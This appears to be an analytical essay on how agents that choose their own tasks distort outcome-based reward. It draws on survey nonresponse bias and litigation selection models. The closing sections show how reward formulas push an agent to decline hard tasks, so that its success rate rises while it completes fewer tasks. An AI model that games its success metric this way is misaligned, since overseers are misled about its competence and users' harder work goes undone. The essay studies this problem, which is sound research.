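# Selection Effects in Outcome-Based Reward When Agents Choose Their Own Tasks

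## How the choice of tasks changes a success rate

Outcome-based reward is a payment or training signal that depends only on whether the final result counts as a success. A salesman on pure commission works under it, and many AI systems that solve mathematics problems or write code are trained with it. It has a weakness when whoever earns the reward also has a say over the tasks, because someone who takes on only easy work will succeed more often without having become any better at it. A selection effect is the gap between a rate among chosen cases and the rate among all cases, when that gap comes from the way someone chose them. Lawsuits are one example, since only some reach trial. Lawyers and economists have argued over how much one can learn from trials about the disputes that never reach them since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein published *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*.

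AI developers apply outcome-based reward through reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as improving a model by "rewarding" it for desirable outputs and "penalising" it for undesirable ones. The reward is a number, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with higher numbers become more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, distinguishes two sources for the number: a program that checks the output, for example by matching an answer or running tests, and a second model, trained on human preferences, that scores it. The program costs little to run, returns the same score every time and is harder for a model to exploit, but it only works for tasks that a program can check, which mostly excludes open-ended helpfulness. Developers can also reward the separate steps of a solution. According to *VeriGate* (2026),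 rewarding only the outcome is comparatively hard to game if the checker is sound, but it gives no direct information about which steps helped. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that successes may also be rare on hard problems.

These comparisons are about whether a model can fool the checker. Task choice is a separate problem, because it makes the success rate misleading even when the checker makes no errors.

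In most published training runs, the model does not choose its own tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems. At each step the trainer drew 32 questions and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program rewarded answers for being correct and, separately, for being in the required format. The algorithm then subtracted the average reward for the group of 16 from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and the format reward is the same for all, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the right ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

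In this kind of training, the questions come from the trainer's own stock, as *F-GRPO* (2026) states, and the model does not choose which ones it gets. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains that, as a result, when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, raising the average reward is the same as raising the model's probability of success, averaged over the trainer's questions. A rising reward therefore means a more able model, at least on those questions.

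Researchers now use the same kind of reward for agents, AI systems that act in software over many steps. Jaloza (2026) reports in *ThinkingBox* on Microsoft's work with reinforcement learning on "terminal-state rewards", which depend on the state in which the agent leaves the system. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes the related benchmark, in which a program compares the final contents of a database with the correct contents. The agent succeeds only if it has made exactly the required changes. The benchmark has 507 tasks with 20 trials each, and crashes and system errors count as failures, so every trial is included in the success rate.

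### Competence and the observed rate

The reference task set is the fixed collection of tasks on which we want to know how well an agent would do. Competence is the share of that set the agent would complete successfully if it had to attempt every task. The attempt rate is the share of offered tasks that the agent attempts. The observed success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks the agent attempted and carried to a recorded result.

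An agent's overall success rate depends on the mix of tasks it is measured on. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task its own probability of success for a given agent and take the mean over the population of tasks. In their small example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the population and 80% of the time on the task that makes up the rest, so its overall rate is 35%. A different mix would change that rate even if the agent stayed the same. Repeated attempts give a more precise success rate on the tasks in the sample, but, as they note, more attempts "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

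An agent can change the mix at several moments. Before starting, it can decline, which for a question means giving no answer. Once at work it can settle, accepting a certain partial result in place of an uncertain final one, as a coding agent does when it hands in a safe fix for half of a bug. Or it can abandon the task and stop without any result. Unless the record keeper counts them as failures, declined and abandoned tasks drop out of the observed success rate, and so do settled ones if the record treats them as neither success nor failure. (Which of these pays, if any, depends on the reward formula.)

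Now take 100 reference tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard, and two agents. Agent A attempts everything. Agent B declines all the hard tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 85% |
| Success on hard tasks | 40% | 20% |
| Attempt rate | 100% | 60% |
| Competence | 70% | 59% |
| Observed success rate | 70% | 85% |
| Tasks completed, out of 100 | 70 | 51 |

Agent A succeeds more often than agent B on easy tasks and twice as often on hard ones, and it completes 19 more tasks. But B's observed success rate is 15 percentage points higher, so ranking or rewarding the agents by that rate favors the less capable one.

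### The size of the gap

The distance between B's 59% and its 85% follows from a short piece of algebra. Give each task in the reference set a probability *a* that the agent attempts it and a probability *p* that the agent succeeds if it does. Competence is the mean of *p*, and the attempt rate is the mean of *a*. Over many rounds the observed success rate is the mean of *a* × *p* divided by the mean of *a*. The covariance of *a* and *p* is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so one can replace the mean of *a* × *p* with the covariance plus that product. Dividing through by the attempt rate leaves:

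**observed success rate = competence + covariance(*a*, *p*) / attempt rate**

The covariance is positive if the agent tends to attempt tasks it is good at, negative if it tends to attempt tasks it is bad at, and zero if how often it attempts a task has no linear relation to how often it succeeds at it.

For B, *a* is 1 on easy tasks and 0 on hard ones. The mean of *a* × *p* is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, and the product of the means is 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.354. The covariance is the difference, 0.156, and dividing it by the attempt rate of 0.6 gives 0.26, which is B's extra 26 points. For A, *a* is 1 on every task, so the covariance is zero. If B had declined 40 tasks at random, its observed rate would have been around 59%. If it had attempted only the hard tasks, the correction would have been −39 points and its observed rate would have been 20%.

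Survey statisticians derived the same result for people who don't answer questionnaires. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits a 1988 paper by Jelke Bethlehem with showing the dependence on covariance, and Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020) gives the formula for surveys in which people select themselves. The gap disappears if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if responding is uncorrelated with the answer. Otherwise it grows as the response rate falls. Bethlehem also shows that at a response rate of 60% the error can be at most 0.816 standard deviations of the quantity being measured. B's success probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.318 across the 100 tasks, so the maximum is 0.816 × 0.318, or about 0.26. B reaches this maximum because it sorts the tasks perfectly. An agent that was worse at judging which tasks are easy would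 gain less.

When each task is either included or left out, the same number can be found more simply. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) calculates the error by multiplying the share missing by the difference between those who respond and those who don't. For B that is 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.20), again 0.26. A low attempt rate alone therefore doesn't show that a success rate is biased. The council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. It also describes a case where the bias is serious. People who do volunteer work answer surveys more readily than people who don't, so surveys with low response rates tend to exaggerate how much volunteering goes on.

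Abandoning tasks can raise the observed success rate even when the covariance across tasks is zero. Suppose a coding agent would succeed on half its runs on each task, but quits half of the failing runs when it sees that the tests aren't passing. Of 100 runs, 50 succeed, 25 fail and 25 leave no result, so the observed success rate is 50 out of 75, or 67%. The covariance across tasks is zero because the agent starts every task and is equally likely to finish each one. The formula accounts for the 17-point gap only when it is applied to single runs, using the covariance between whether a run has a recorded result and whether it would have succeeded.

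The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula of this kind in 2018, which uses what happened in each case, recorded or not, in place of probabilities. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applies it to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The correlation between answering the survey and voting for Donald Trump averaged only about −0.0044 across the states. But when respondents are a tiny fraction of the electorate, as they were here, even a correlation that small produces a large error, and the unweighted estimates of Trump's share were typically off by 13 percentage points. In Texas, the estimate from 4,222 respondents was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 19. I see no reason for a long log of self-chosen tasks to be safer than a big poll, since adding entries shrinks the margin of error without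 removing the bias.

### Lawsuits as chosen cases

A lawsuit is a dispute that one party takes to court. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes the process in the American federal system. The plaintiff, who sues, files a complaint and delivers a copy to the defendant, whom the plaintiff blames for some harm. The complaint describes the harm and asks the court for a remedy, often money. The two sides must then exchange information about the case. They often settle at this stage, typically with the defendant paying an agreed sum and the plaintiff dropping the claim. If they can't agree, the case may go to trial, where a judge or jury hears the evidence and decides. The plaintiff wins by showing that the claim is more likely true than not.

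Few cases reach trial. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, 407,379 federal civil cases ended in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. Not all the other cases settled. Klerman and Lee point out in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) that judges resolve many cases without a trial by ruling on the parties' motions. They put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and note that in other countries it is often 20% or lower.

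The trial win rate is the share of cases decided at trial that the plaintiff wins. It is an observed success rate, with disputes in place of tasks and reaching trial in place of attempting. Put B's numbers to work again: of 100 disputes, let 60 be strong for the plaintiff, who would win 85% of them at trial, and 40 weak, with a 20% chance. If the strong ones settle and the weak ones go to trial, plaintiffs win 20% of trials, though they would have won 59% had every case been tried. With the sorting reversed they win 85%. Priest and Klein's basic claim was that the cases that go to trial are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of disputes, and Klerman and Lee find that it holds up under nearly all later models and in most of the data. (The better-known claim, that plaintiffs' win rates tend towards 50%, has done much worse.)

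Nobody can hold a trial in a case that has settled, so the plaintiffs' success rate over all disputes is seldom knowable. AI researchers have an advantage because they can often make an agent attempt the tasks it declined.

### Who does the choosing

B's record would be the same if B were willing to try any task but its user gave it only the 60 easy ones. The algebra doesn't depend on who chooses the tasks, so a gap between competence and observed success rate is not by itself evidence that an agent has learned to avoid hard tasks.

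If the agent chooses its tasks, its reward can influence the choice, and training may strengthen a habit of declining tasks. If users choose, the observed success rate depends on their guesses about what the agent can do. They may keep the difficult tasks for themselves or hand over the ones they couldn't do, and changing the agent's reward would not directly affect either choice.

In court, the opponent also influences which cases are tried. A defendant who expects to lose may offer a plaintiff with an excellent case enough to settle before a verdict. Because a settlement needs both sides' consent, the disputes that go to trial are those in which at least one side preferred to fight. A plaintiff's record at trial can therefore be worse than the plaintiff's cases deserve.

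## Economic models of which disputes reach trial

How far a trial record departs from the merits of the underlying disputes depends on why some opponents fail to settle. A trial costs both sides money, so some settlement would usually leave both better off. Economists have two main explanations for why they don't reach one. In Priest and Klein's 1984 model, both sides make honest mistakes in estimating the strength of the case, and they go to trial when their estimates are too far apart for them to settle. In other models from the same period, one side knows more than the other about the likely result (asymmetric information). The two explanations lead to different predictions about who wins at trial.

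### The Priest-Klein model

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a traffic accident on a road with a 30-mile-per-hour speed limit. The driver is liable if and only if she was speeding. Her true speed is a point on a line, and the speed limit is the legal standard, which separates the disputes the plaintiff would win from those the plaintiff would lose. Neither side knows the exact speed. The driver remembers glancing at the speedometer, the plaintiff saw the car coming, and both have talked to witnesses. Each has an estimate equal to the true speed plus an error. Priest and Klein assume that the two errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero.

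Each side then turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. In Klerman and Lee's example, a plaintiff whose estimate falls exactly on the standard puts the probability at 50%, because half of the bell curve lies on either side. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, the defendant puts it at 16%. If both estimates are then lowered by two standard deviations, well into the region where defendants win, the plaintiff's probability drops to 2.2% and the defendant's to 0.1%. The two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but the gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 34 percentage points to about 2.

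Settlement depends on the gap in probabilities. Suppose a win is worth $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing. A plaintiff who expects to win half the time will take no less than $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 16% will pay no more than $16,000 + $10,000 = $26,000. No sum suits both, so they go to trial. In the dispute far from the standard, the defendant would pay up to $10,100 and the plaintiff would on average lose money at trial, so they settle. In general, a dispute goes to trial if:

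**plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (trial costs − settlement costs) / damages**

This is the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, in which the costs are both sides' combined. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2, so a gap of 0.34 leads to trial and a gap of 0.02 doesn't. Priest and Klein put the threshold at one third, the usual share of recoveries that American plaintiffs' lawyers take. Klerman and Lee object that a lawyer who takes a third either way doesn't make a trial more expensive than a settlement.

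The condition makes close disputes much likelier to reach trial. For a dispute exactly on the standard, each side's probability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the plaintiff's exceeds the defendant's by more than 0.2 in 0.8² / 2 = 32% of cases. Two standard deviations away, the chance of a trial is about 9%, and at three it is 1.4%. It falls equally fast in both directions. If only close disputes go to trial, and about as many of them lie just above the standard as just below it, plaintiffs will win about half. (An agent that picks its own tasks has nobody to disagree with, so this particular pull towards 50% has no counterpart there.)

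Oddly, a plaintiff with a 2% chance of winning can extract a settlement in the model, because Priest and Klein assume the threat to sue is always credible. But a defendant might well refuse to pay, since the plaintiff would lose money by going to court. They also assume that two sides who could both gain from a deal always reach one, although hard bargaining can prevent it.

### The hypotheses and their proofs

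Priest and Klein backed their claims with simulations and diagrams, and left it unclear exactly what they were claiming. Klerman and Lee separate five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, the trial win rate approaches 50% as both sides' estimates become more accurate | Proved |
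| Fifty-percent bias | With equal stakes, the trial win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if errors are small enough, otherwise only sometimes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | Proved as a limit |
| No inferences | The trial win rate reveals nothing about the legal standard or those who apply it | False in general |

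Lee and Klerman (2016) supplied the proofs in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, 32 years after the model was published. They kept Priest and Klein's trial condition, including the assumption that the two sides settle whenever they can. They allowed disputes to follow almost any distribution along the line, provided that its density is continuous, positive everywhere and never infinite. The errors don't have to be normal or independent of each other.

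If *z* is a dispute's distance from the legal standard *s*, measured in standard deviations (σ) of the parties' error, then the chance of a trial depends only on *z* and can be written *t*(*z*). With *g* as the density of disputes, the trial win rate is the integral of *t*(*z*) × *g*(*s* + σ*z*) over positive *z*, divided by the same integral over all *z*. As σ shrinks towards zero, *g*(*s* + σ*z*) approaches *g*(*s*), a constant that cancels out. The win rate therefore approaches the share of the area under *t* that lies at positive *z*, which is one half because *t* is symmetric around zero. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the integrals are finite, so that the limit can be taken inside them.

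Lee and Klerman also dealt with a problem in how Priest and Klein's litigants form their beliefs. The original formula treats disputes as evenly spread along the line, but if strong cases are rare, a plaintiff whose evidence looks strong should suspect that it's misleading and lower their estimate. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach 2013) calls the original formula an error. The choice of formula doesn't affect the limits, which Lee and Klerman proved both for litigants who make this correction and those who don't.

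A limit is only useful if real disputes are near it. Suppose disputes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in Priest and Klein's simulations, and the legal standard is one standard deviation above the average dispute. Plaintiffs would win 16% of cases if all of them went to trial. With a threshold of 0.2, the model gives roughly these results:

| Standard deviation of each side's error | Share of disputes that reach trial | Trial win rate |
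|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 48% |

The win rate gets close to 50% only when almost no cases go to trial. Priest and Klein thought this was true of American courts, because about 1% of cases reached trial and they assumed the other 99% had settled. Klerman and Lee reply that the actual settlement rate, around two thirds, implies that parties make much larger errors in predicting trial outcomes.

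In this example the trial win rate is always closer to 50% than the 16% for all disputes, as the bias hypothesis requires, because the disputes follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that plaintiffs are in the right in 50 of 80 disputes far from the standard and in 5 of 20 disputes close to it. Plaintiffs would win 55% of all 100 disputes. If only the close ones go to trial, they win 25%, which is further from 50%. With still smaller errors, only disputes right next to the standard would reach trial, and the win rate would move back towards 50%. Lee and Klerman showed that, if litigants use Priest and Klein's formula, the bias hypothesis holds for errors of any size when the distribution of disputes is symmetric and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The normal distribution has both properties, and neither is enough by itself.

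Unequal stakes can move the plaintiff win rate away from half. A verdict for the plaintiff may damage a manufacturer's reputation or help other people sue, so the company can lose more than the plaintiff gains. If it stands to lose twice as much, the trial condition gives the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning half weight. Suppose the plaintiff estimates that chance at 90% and the defendant at 60%. With equal stakes the gap is 0.3, above a threshold of 0.2, and they go to trial. With the half weight it is 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15, and they settle. A weaker case, with estimates of 50% and 4%, still goes to trial because 0.25 − 0.04 is just above 0.2. The defendant settles the cases it is likely to lose and fights the others, so plaintiffs win less than half of trials. In patent suits the plaintiff can have more at stake, since a patent holder who loses may be unable to sue anyone else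 over the same patent. Once the plaintiff's stake exceeds the defendant's by enough (by 20% or more with a threshold of 0.2), even cases the plaintiff is certain to win go to trial, and in the limit plaintiffs win every time.

### When one side knows more

Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, modeled how a difference in knowledge can prevent a settlement even when neither side makes a mistake. For example, a surgeon may know that an operation went wrong, while the patient, who was unconscious, can only guess. In the model, the defendant knows the probability of losing, while the plaintiff knows only how that probability varies among defendants. The plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Defendants with a high chance of losing accept, and the rest go to trial.

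Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, used a simple version of this model with two types of dispute. Suppose costs and damages are the same as before, and half the defendants have an 80% chance of losing while the other half have a 20% chance. The first type expects a trial to cost $80,000 + $10,000 = $90,000, and the second expects $30,000. The plaintiff can demand $30,000, which everyone will pay, or $90,000, which only the likely losers will pay. Taking the others to trial yields an expected $20,000 − $10,000 = $10,000, so the higher demand brings in $50,000 on average, and the plaintiff chooses it. Plaintiffs then win 20% of trials, though at trial they would have won 80% of the settled disputes and 50% of all disputes.

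In the reverse case, the plaintiff knows the chance of winning and the defendant makes the offer. An offer of $10,000 satisfies the plaintiffs with a 20% chance and sends the others to trial. This costs the defendant an average of $50,000 per dispute. Satisfying every plaintiff would take $70,000, so the defendant offers $10,000. Plaintiffs then win 80% of trials, even though the disputes and the courts are the same as before.

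Other win rates are just as easy to produce. With informed defendants, the higher demand is more profitable for the plaintiff if the difference between the two probabilities exceeds the ratio of total trial costs to damages, multiplied by the number of weak disputes per strong one. Here the difference is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.2. As long as this condition holds and a trial against the less vulnerable defendants is worth its cost, the trial win rate equals the lower probability, whatever its value. Shavell proved that any trial win rate is possible, regardless of what share of the settled cases plaintiffs would have won at trial. He concluded that 50% isn't a central tendency "either in theory or in fact".

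Defendants may also reveal what they know through their own offers. In Hylton's (2000) *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, defendants know whether they took the care the law requires, and courts sometimes err. Careful defendants make low offers. Some careless ones copy them, and plaintiffs reject some low offers to make copying risky. Most careless defendants pay more to settle instead, so careful defendants are overrepresented at trial. If courts are equally likely to err in either direction, plaintiffs generally win less than half of their trials, except when stakes are low and most defendants were careless.

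Hylton finds that, counterintuitively, the plaintiffs' win rate can fall when courts become more likely to hold careful defendants liable. Careless defendants may respond by settling more often, leaving a larger share of careful ones at trial. In the extreme case, suing is profitable even against a defendant known to have been careful. Careless defendants then gain nothing by imitating careful ones, so they all settle, and plaintiffs win at trial only when the court makes a mistake.

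In signaling models, where the informed side makes the offer, the same logic sends cases of every strength to trial. For informed defendants whose chances of losing range up to 100%, Gelbach gives the probability of a trial as 1 − exp(−(1 − *q*) / *K*), where *q* is the defendant's chance of losing and *K* is total trial costs divided by damages. If *K* is 0.2, a defendant with a 20% chance of losing goes to trial 98% of the time, and one with an 80% chance goes 63% of the time. Plaintiffs have to reject low offers that often to keep defendants with bad cases from making them too.

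In all these models, the cases that reach trial tend to favor the side with better information, and they include cases that side is almost certain to win. In Priest and Klein's model, such one-sided cases settle. Lee and Klerman remark that many lawyers and scholars find it more plausible that close cases go to trial.

### When both sides know something

Usually each side in a dispute knows something the other doesn't. An employee who sues over a dismissal knows how the supervisor treated her, and the employer knows how her work compared with her colleagues'. Each also has some information about what the other knows better. Klerman, Lee and Liu kept Priest and Klein's line and two noisy estimates, but had the litigants bargain explicitly and learn from each other's offers. They also let courts make errors, so even a weak case can be worth taking to trial.

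When one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, close cases still go to trial more often than extreme ones, but plaintiffs no longer win half. Plaintiffs who make the offer settle nearly all the cases they seem likely to lose, as well as the near-certain wins. They are somewhat more likely to win than to lose the remaining cases, so they win more than half of trials. If defendants make the offer, plaintiffs win less than half. The advantage of making the offer shifts the trial win rate here, as an advantage in information does in Bebchuk's model.

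Klerman and colleagues also tried a procedure in which each side submits a secret figure. If the defendant's figure is at least as high as the plaintiff's, they settle at the average, and otherwise they go to trial. When the two sides have equal costs and bargain equally aggressively, close cases go to trial, and for some values of the costs plaintiffs win 50% of trials. But the model has many equilibria, and if one side bargains harder, the plaintiffs' win rate can be far from 50%. Even a 50% rate doesn't show that close cases went to trial. In Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman's earlier model of the same procedure, extreme cases go to trial when trial costs are low, and plaintiffs still win half because near-certain wins and near-certain losses balance.

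Klerman and Lee know of only one model without selection effects. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) discuss it in connection with records from New York in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*.

### One framework for the models

Gelbach showed that these seemingly different models can all be reduced to the same three elements, which together make up a model's "reduced form": how the two sides' beliefs about the plaintiff's chances vary across disputes, how often plaintiffs would actually win given each pair of beliefs, and how likely a trial is given each pair. These three determine the trial rate and the trial win rate, whatever the model assumes about bargaining.

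Shavell's example with informed defendants fits the framework. The uninformed plaintiff always believes the plaintiff's chance of winning is 50%, the average for all disputes, while the defendant correctly believes it is either 20% or 80%. With a threshold of 0.2, Priest and Klein's condition predicts a trial against the 20% defendant, because the gap between the two estimates is 0.3, and a settlement with the 80% defendant, because the gap is −0.3. Shavell's model gives the same outcomes. Gelbach proved that a generalized Priest-Klein model, in which costs and stakes may vary from case to case, can reproduce the reduced form of any litigation model.

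Researchers will therefore seldom be able to tell from court records alone which model is right. Gelbach derived two tests that could rule out the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, but they require data on costs and stakes and assume that litigants' beliefs are right on average. If 10% of disputes go to trial, one of the tests requires net trial costs above 90% of what the plaintiff stands to win.

Gelbach also extended Shavell's result to litigants with almost perfect information. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, and both sides know the outcome in 980, which settle. In 10 of the others, each side is certain of winning, and these go to trial. In the last 10, each side is certain of losing, and these settle too. If plaintiffs win 3 of the 10 trials, their win rate is 30%. Cutting the misjudged disputes from 20 to 2 makes both sides more accurate without changing the expected 30%, so accuracy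 alone doesn't drive the win rate to one half. In Lee and Klerman's theorem, greater accuracy has that effect because both sides make the same kind of error around the true facts, whereas in Gelbach's example the defendant is right more often when the two disagree.

### Inferring legal change from win rates

Priest and Klein thought that plaintiffs' win rates would stay roughly constant whatever the law. If the law became friendlier to plaintiffs, litigants would adjust their settlements and a new set of close cases would reach trial. Many researchers concluded from this that win rates were useless for studying the law.

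Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that this is true only in the limit, where there are no trials to study. When there are trials, litigants are making errors, and selection is partial. In the bell-curve example, if the legal standard moves down to the average dispute, plaintiffs deserve to win 50% of all disputes instead of 16%. With an error of 0.2, the trial win rate rises from about 40% to 50%. That is less than a third of the true change, but a study would need only around 400 trials before and 400 after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With an error of 0.05, it would need nearly 7,000 of each. Klerman and Lee also concluded that in models with asymmetric information, under a wide range of assumptions, a law that is sufficiently more favorable to plaintiffs raises their win rate. But a change in damages can move the rate either way.

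In a 2016 revision of the paper on reduced forms, Gelbach called this too optimistic. A change in the law that makes plaintiffs more likely to win a given case also changes which cases settle. Klerman and Lee prove that the second effect cannot outweigh the first, but only under certain assumptions about the distribution of disputes.

For the Priest-Klein model, the assumption is log-concavity. Gelbach points out that Student's *t* distribution with 50 degrees of freedom looks almost identical to a normal distribution but isn't log-concave. No one could tell from data which of the two describes the merits of disputes, especially since merit is an abstraction here. But log-concavity is sufficient for the result, not necessary, so its failure in the far tails doesn't mean that win rates will mislead. Lee and Klerman, however, report that if litigants know the distribution of disputes and make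 small enough errors, a change in the plaintiffs' favor may lower the win rate.

The objection to the asymmetric-information result is more serious. Gelbach describes three types of informed defendants and a change in the law that turns some of the safest ones into riskier ones. The effect can be seen in an example of 12 disputes with the usual costs and damages, where the plaintiff chooses the most profitable demand each time.

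| | Old law | New law, version A | New law, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes with a 20% chance for the plaintiff | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Disputes with a 50% chance | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Disputes with an 80% chance | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Most profitable demand | $90,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Disputes that reach trial | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Win rate if every dispute went to trial | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Trial win rate | 35% | 44% | 20% |

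Both versions help plaintiffs, but only version A raises their win rate at trial. In version A, three weak disputes become strong and the plaintiff's demand stays the same. In version B, the three weak disputes become middling. There are now so many middling disputes that the plaintiff does better by lowering the demand to settle them. Only the weakest disputes then go to trial, and the win rate falls from 35% to 20%.

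Klerman and Lee assume that the change multiplies the number of disputes by a factor that never falls as the plaintiff's chance of winning rises. This allows version A, where the factors are 1/4, 1 and 7/4, but excludes version B, where they are 1/4, 7/4 and 1. Gelbach considers the assumption hardly different from assuming that selection effects are too small to matter. I would put it less strongly, because the assumption describes many ordinary changes, and a large enough shift towards strong cases would satisfy it. But a researcher who sees only trials can't check whether it holds.

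### When a win rate is uninformative

Without assumptions about selection, a trial win rate puts only loose limits on the rate for all disputes. If 5% of disputes reach trial and plaintiffs win 40% of those, their win rate over all disputes could be anything from 2%, if they would have lost every other case, to 97%, if they would have won them all. Narrowing that range requires knowing something about how disputes were selected for trial. A trial win rate of 20% might come from weak claims, or from average claims against defendants who knew their own cases well. A researcher can't tell these apart without knowing which side had better information, made the offers or had more to lose.

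If both sides make small, similar errors in predicting verdicts, the win rate at trial depends on their relative stakes and hardly at all on the law. Very few disputes would then reach trial. When the errors are larger, a change in the win rate is still ambiguous if the law also changed which disputes settle, or if damages changed at the same time.

A change in the trial rate can sometimes warn of such a shift. In version B above, trials fall from 8 of the 12 disputes to 1, which would make anyone hesitate to compare the win rates. But the mix of cases going to trial can change even when the trial rate doesn't. Gelbach gives an example with four equally common types of dispute, two of which go to trial under the old law. The new law leads one of these types to settle and one of the others to go to trial instead. Half of all disputes still reach trial, but the plaintiffs' win rate may move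 in either direction.

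## What different reward formulas make an agent attempt, settle or abandon

In Priest and Klein's model of litigation, the two sides settle most cases with a clear likely winner and take the close ones to trial. An agent that chooses its own tasks decides alone, and no opponent will pay it to drop an easy one, so it tends to keep the tasks it expects to complete and leave the rest.

Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, points out that in theories where one side is better informed, that side goes to trial only when it expects to win. As fewer cases reach trial, the plaintiffs' win rate moves towards 100% if plaintiffs are better informed and towards 0% if defendants are, rather than towards 50%. An agent that chooses its tasks alone resembles the better-informed side. Suppose its chances of success are spread evenly from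 0% to 100% across the reference tasks. If it attempts only the half it is most likely to complete, it succeeds 75% of the time, and if it attempts only the top tenth, it succeeds 95% of the time. If it attempted the tenth closest to even odds, as in a lawsuit between equally well-informed opponents, it would succeed 50% of the time.

How far an agent goes in this direction depends on what it earns for succeeding, failing, declining and stopping.

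### Choosing tasks and getting better at them

An agent can raise its reward by getting better at its tasks or by changing which tasks it attempts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommendation system whose owner measures how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can learn to predict better, or it can drive away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

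The two routes can be separated with a little algebra. As before, let *a* be the probability that the agent attempts a task and *p* the probability that it succeeds if it does. A success earns 1, a failure costs *L* and declining earns *r*. The expected reward from the task is *a* × (*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *a*) × *r*. Training proceeds in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. For a small change in *a* and *p*:

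**change in reward = [*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) − *r*] × change in *a* + (1 + *L*) × *a* × change in *p***

The term with the square brackets is the choice part. It pushes the agent to attempt the task more often if an attempt is worth more than declining, and less often if it isn't. The other term, the skill part, always pushes the agent toward a higher chance of success, but its size is proportional to how often the agent attempts the task.

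If an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at a task and receives 1 for success, −3 for failure and 0 for declining, its expected reward for attempting is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the choice part pushes it to attempt the task less. If it currently attempts the task half the time, raising its chance of success by one percentage point adds 0.02 to its expected reward. Once it attempts the task only 1% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.0004, which leaves it almost no incentive to get better. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, identify the same dependence in language models that can decline questions. A model that has nearly stopped answering gets too little practice to learn that answering could earn more reward than declining.

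In ordinary training, the trainer chooses the questions, so *a* is always 1 and only the skill part remains. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) similarly splits a classifier's gradient into a part that treats the data as fixed and a "performative" part that captures how the classifier changes the data.

A learner may also fail to act on the part of its incentive that comes from choosing tasks. In small test environments, Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary learning algorithms ignored opportunities to make their future tasks easier. The algorithms often took these opportunities when an outer procedure repeatedly copied the best performers among several learners.

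Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, make a similar division after training, by counting errors. The remaining errors equal the original errors minus the net number the model has learned to get right, minus the number it avoids by declining. Suppose a model got 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training it would get 5 more right, and it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong. That leaves 40 − 5 − 24 = 11 errors in 70 answers, or 16%. If it had declined the same questions without improving its answers, the error rate would have been 23%.

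### Success rates and success counts

Suppose the reward is the observed success rate, with declined tasks left out. An agent that has attempted *n* tasks with success rate *R* considers another, which has success probability *p*. If it attempts the task, its expected success rate becomes (*nR* + *p*) / (*n* + 1), a change of (*p* − *R*) / (*n* + 1). The extra task therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of success is above the agent's current average.

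Agent A from the earlier example succeeds at 90% of its 60 easy tasks and 40% of its 40 hard ones, for an average of 70%. Its success rate on the hard tasks is below that average, so A should drop them. Doing so raises its average to 90% but reduces the number of tasks it completes from 70 to 54.

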